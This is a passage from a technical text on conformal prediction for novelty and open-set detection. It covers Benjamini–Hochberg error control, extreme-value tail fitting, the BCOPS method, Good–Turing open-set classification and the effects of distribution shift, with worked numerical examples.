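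The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses these p-values to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected inputs that come from known classes. This rate matters to an analyst who has to look at every rejected input. The procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. The p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration sample, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration samples, even without the correction. Hennhöfer and colleagues tested it on the Shuttle data set with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 20%. The observed share of false alarms was 18%, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

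Small calibration samples are a problem here too. With 99 held-out distances, 1,000 new inputs and a target of 5%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is low enough only if $k$ is at least 200. The procedure therefore rejects either nothing or at least 200 inputs.

### Beyond the largest held-out distance

A conformal p-value cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out distances. With 99 distances, a test at $\alpha=0.001$ never rejects anything, so it satisfies the guarantee but misses every novelty. The test needs at least 999 distances, and with exactly 999 it rejects only inputs beyond the largest of them. The true rate at which it rejects known-class inputs then has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, and exceeds 0.001 for 37% of calibration sets. Reducing the standard deviation to a fifth of the mean requires about 25,000 distances.

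A curve fitted to the tail has no such floor. Suppose 20 of the 99 distances exceed 4 units, so the tail holds about 20% of the class. For a false rejection rate of 0.1%, only one in 200 of the tail's members may exceed the threshold, and any fitted curve gives a value for that threshold. The next table compares three curves scaled to give the same threshold at a 5% false rejection rate.

| Tail beyond 4 units | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 0.1% |
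|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 2 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Exponential | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Generalized Pareto, $\xi=0.2$ | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Conformal, 99 distances | fifth largest | none |

Twenty tail values are too few to tell such curves apart reliably. If the tail is exponential and the designer uses the Weibull threshold of 6.7, the actual false rejection rate is 1.3% instead of the intended 0.1%. Fitting a curve helps much less with the 5% threshold. Even if the designer knows that the tail is exponential, the fitted threshold varies only about a fifth less between samples than the fifth-largest distance does.

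Using the Weibull score as the conformal score doesn't combine the strengths of the two methods, because within one class the Weibull fit leaves the ranks, and therefore the p-values, unchanged. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can replace the ranks with a smooth density estimate, which yields p-values below the floor, but they note that this loses the finite-sample guarantee. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest surprisals, where the surprisal of an observation is minus the logarithm of its estimated density. The resulting tail probabilities are accurate in large samples if the fitted parameters are, which is also a weaker guarantee than the conformal one. Engelke and colleagues state more generally that any guarantee for regions without data needs additional assumptions.

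### Extreme conformal prediction

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) combines the two approaches for regression, where the aim is an interval that contains a future value with very high probability. Ordinary conformal intervals become infinitely wide when $\alpha<1/(n+1)$. Pasche and colleagues instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores and use it to extrapolate the threshold. Because the fit may put the threshold too low, they use the upper end of the threshold's confidence interval.

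Let $U$ be the upper end of an interval that contains the true $(1-\alpha_1)$-quantile of the scores with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$. Then $U$ is no smaller than the quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha_2$, and when this holds, a new score is at most $U$ with probability at least $1-\alpha_1$. So if $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\ge1-\alpha$, the new score exceeds $U$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.001$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ can both be about 0.0005.

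The proposition concerns only scores, so it would also apply to distances from a known class, although Pasche and colleagues tested it only on regression. Unlike the ordinary conformal guarantee, it relies on distributional assumptions, because the confidence interval must have its stated coverage, and that depends on the tail model.

The safety margin can be large. In the example with 20 tail values, suppose the designer knows that the tail is exponential and estimates its scale as 1. The simple threshold for 0.1% is 9.3 units. The proposition raises it to about 18 to allow for uncertainty in the scale, ignoring any uncertainty about where the tail begins. This protects known classes but also enlarges the region where unknown ones can be accepted. A ball with the larger radius has nearly four times the area in the plane and about 46,000 times the volume in 16 dimensions.

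In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and $\alpha$ from 0.001 down to 0.00001, the simple fit covered too few new values when samples were small and $\alpha$ was very low. An interval based on the profile likelihood reached the target coverage in every setting when the regression model was exact, and fell slightly short in one setting with a learned model. In the hardest case, with only 50 tail values, computing this interval caused numerical problems in 85% of repetitions.

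Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the ordinary method gave infinite intervals, while theirs were finite and met the target for every forecasting model. The expected number of exceedances at that level is only 1.4 over the test period, so this is a weak check of the most extreme threshold.

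### One test per class and the empty set

To protect rare classes, which a pooled test can reject almost entirely, one can compute a separate p-value $p_k(x)$ for each known class $k$ from held-out members of that class. The classifier then returns a set of labels,

$$C(x)=\{k:\ p_k(x)>\alpha\},$$

and rejects the input as unknown if the set is empty. A member of class $k$ has its own label in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the mix of classes, so the false rejection rate is at most $\alpha$ in every class.

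The prediction set also distinguishes ambiguous inputs from novel ones. An input where classes A and B overlap gets both labels, and the point (1000, 0) gets none, provided the score measures distance. But adding known classes can only enlarge the accepted region. Each class also needs its own calibration examples, at least 19 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 999 for $\alpha=0.001$.

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, looked for the score that makes these sets most useful. One candidate, the density $f_k$ of each class, gives the minimum-volume set for that class but ignores what distinguishes the classes, so two classes that differ in only one of ten features often both end up in the prediction set. Another, the ratio of $f_k$ to the density of all training data, separates the known classes well but can stay high far from all of them, as softmax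 does.

Their method, BCOPS, compares $f_k$ with the density of the unlabelled inputs that the system has to classify. They model these inputs as a mixture of the known classes, in possibly new proportions, and an unknown class. For each known class, BCOPS trains a two-class classifier to separate that class's examples from half of the unlabelled inputs. It uses the classifier's output as the score for the other half, and conformal calibration gives the guarantee. Inputs from an unknown class that is common among the unlabelled inputs get low scores for every known class.

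Guan and Tibshirani compared the three scores on simulated data with ten features. The two known classes differed in the first feature. The unknown class made up a third of the test inputs and was shifted in the second feature.

| Score | Unknown inputs rejected | Known inputs given only their own label | Coverage of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |
| Class density | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
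| Ratio to training data | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |

All three methods guarantee 95% coverage and come close to it in the test, but they miss 16%, 54% and 80% of novelties, respectively. In a test on handwritten digits where only the digits 0 to 5 were known, BCOPS again rejected unknown digits best but did slightly worse than the training-data ratio on known ones.

BCOPS's advantage comes from using unlabelled examples of the unknown class. If another new class appears after training, the limit on false rejections still holds, but BCOPS may be no better than the other scores at detecting that class.

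Guan and Tibshirani also estimate what share of unknown inputs the classifier rejects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new inputs get an empty set, 80% of the inputs come from known classes, and the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of those. Then 40 of the rejected inputs are known and 160 are unknown, which is 80% of the 200 unknown inputs. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed share of known inputs. Assuming 75% instead of 80% lowers the estimate to 65%.

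To estimate that share consistently, the method needs regions of its learned scores where known classes are common and the unknown class never occurs. This is again an assumption about the unknown class. Guan and Tibshirani used the estimate to choose $\alpha=0.0005$ on the KDD Cup '99 network intrusion data, where new types of attack made up about 3.5% of the test records. They estimated that BCOPS would reject 95% of the new attacks at that level.

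### Counting labels seen only once

Separate tests are impractical for a face collection with two or three photographs per person. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. They assume instead that all $n+1$ labelled examples, including the new one, are exchangeable, so a new label is one not yet seen. Ordinary conformal sets contain only labels already seen, so their coverage cannot exceed one minus the probability of a new label. If half of all new inputs show new people, sets with a nominal 90% guarantee have at most 50% coverage.

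I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated the probability of meeting a new species by the share of the sample that consists of species seen exactly once. Xie and colleagues turn this into a test of the hypothesis that the next label is new. If $M_1$ labels occur once among $n$ examples, their p-value is

$$\psi=\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}.$$

To see why it works, let $M$ be the number of labels that occur once after the new example is added to the sample. If the new example's label has not occurred before, $M=M_1+1$ and $\psi=M/(n+1)$. By exchangeability, the new example is as likely as any other to have one of these $M$ labels, so given $M$ its label is new with probability $M/(n+1)$. The probability that the label is new and $\psi\le u$ is therefore the average of $M/(n+1)$ with values above $u$ replaced by zero, which is at most $u$.

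This version does not use the content of the new photograph. A more powerful version trains a score on people who appear at least twice, so that photographs resembling theirs score high. It then replaces $M_1$ in the formula with the number of singletons that score at least as high as the new photograph. With 2,000 photographs, 600 of them of people who appear once, the first version always gives a p-value of $601/2001=0.30$. In the second, if only 79 singletons score at least as high as the new photograph, the p-value is $80/2001=0.04$, and a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the person has not been seen before.

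The classifier returns a set of known labels and may add a "joker", a symbol for every label not yet seen. It leaves the joker out only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the label is new. If a second test rejects the hypothesis that the label is known, the set may contain only the joker.

The true label can be missing from the set in three ways: the label is known but fails the ordinary conformal test, the label is new but the set lacks the joker, or the label is known but the set contains only the joker. The three steps limit the probabilities of these events to $\alpha_{\text{class}}$, $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$, respectively. If the three levels add up to $\alpha$, the set contains the true label, or the joker if that label is new, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

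Unlike the earlier conformal tests, this bounds the fraction of all inputs that have a new label and a prediction set without the joker. It does not bound the fraction of new-label inputs that are missed. If 5% of inputs have new labels and $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ is 0.05, the classifier could miss all of them. Even this bound assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the collected data, so it does not cover a class that starts to occur only after data collection.

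Xie and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a coverage target of 80%. They compared it with conformal versions of existing open-set classifiers, which treat "unknown" as one more label. That label covers everyone absent from the training part, including people who appear only in the calibration part, so any set containing it is counted in the table as containing all those people. "Nearest photograph" uses the distance to the closest training photograph, rescaled with the Good–Turing estimate. The two OpenMax rows show a simplified version and one that follows the original revision rule.

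| Method | Labels listed, 2,000 photographs | New people covered | Labels listed, 6,000 photographs | New people covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing method | 1.8 | 92% | 1.7 | 55% |
| Nearest photograph | 32.6 | 80% | 6.7 | 83% |
| OpenMax, simplified | 70.0 | 100% | 66.2 | 100% |
| OpenMax, original rule | 1,199 | 100% | 19.6 | 0% |

With 6,000 photographs, the original OpenMax rule never used its unknown label, so it missed every new person. New people were so rare that it still reached the 80% coverage target, as the other methods did. The comparison puts OpenMax at a disadvantage because two or three photographs per person are too few to fit a Weibull curve for each one.

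The Good–Turing method lists far fewer names, but its joker is less precise than it appears from the table. With 2,000 photographs, the method included the joker in 77% of sets, although only 33% of the test photographs showed new people. With 6,000 photographs, it covered fewer new people than the nearest-photograph method. The tested version also chooses its three levels from the data and adjusts them for the estimated share of new labels. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the finite-sample guarantee covers only fixed levels. The adjustment has a proof for large samples, but only experiments support choosing the levels from the data.

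### When the known classes change

Exchangeability fails as soon as known inputs look different from those in the calibration sample. Suppose the tail of the earlier example is exponential and a new camera lengthens all distances by 20%. The threshold set to reject 5% of known inputs then rejects 12%, and the one set to reject 0.1% rejects 0.47%. The rarer error grows by a larger factor, whether the threshold came from a count or from a fitted curve. If distances shrink instead, false rejections become rarer and the guarantee still holds, but a novelty has to lie farther out relative to the known inputs to be detected.

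A change in the mix of classes can invalidate a pooled test even if each class stays the same. If the test rejects 1% of class A and 9% of class B, it rejects 5% overall when the classes are equally common and 8.2% when B makes up 90% of the inputs. Separate tests for each class, as in BCOPS, avoid this problem. Xie and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such changes because it averages over labels, and they leave this case to future work. Hennhöfer and colleagues also warn about measurements taken in sequence or at neighbouring places, where the order or location carries information.

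Unknown inputs in the calibration sample usually cause the opposite error. If five of the 99 held-out examples belong to an unknown class and lie far out, the cutoff, which is the fifth-largest distance, is set by the nearest of those five. The test then rejects hardly any known inputs, but it accepts every novelty closer than those five. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination often makes the test too cautious in practice. The false rejection rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if the contaminating examples tend to score lower than the known ones, for instance because the score is poor or because someone chose the examples to mislead.

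A weighted conformal test can correct for some changes by counting each calibration example according to its similarity to the new input, so that outdated examples matter less. Pasche and colleagues did this for the river data, where flow depends on snowmelt and rain. Their weights follow a yearly cosine curve and are largest for days in the same season as the forecast. This worked because the seasons repeat and the calibration period contained all of them. Weighting cannot correct for a change when known inputs no longer resemble any calibration examples. Pasche and colleagues excluded all measurements after 1999 because of a major shift in the data's distribution.
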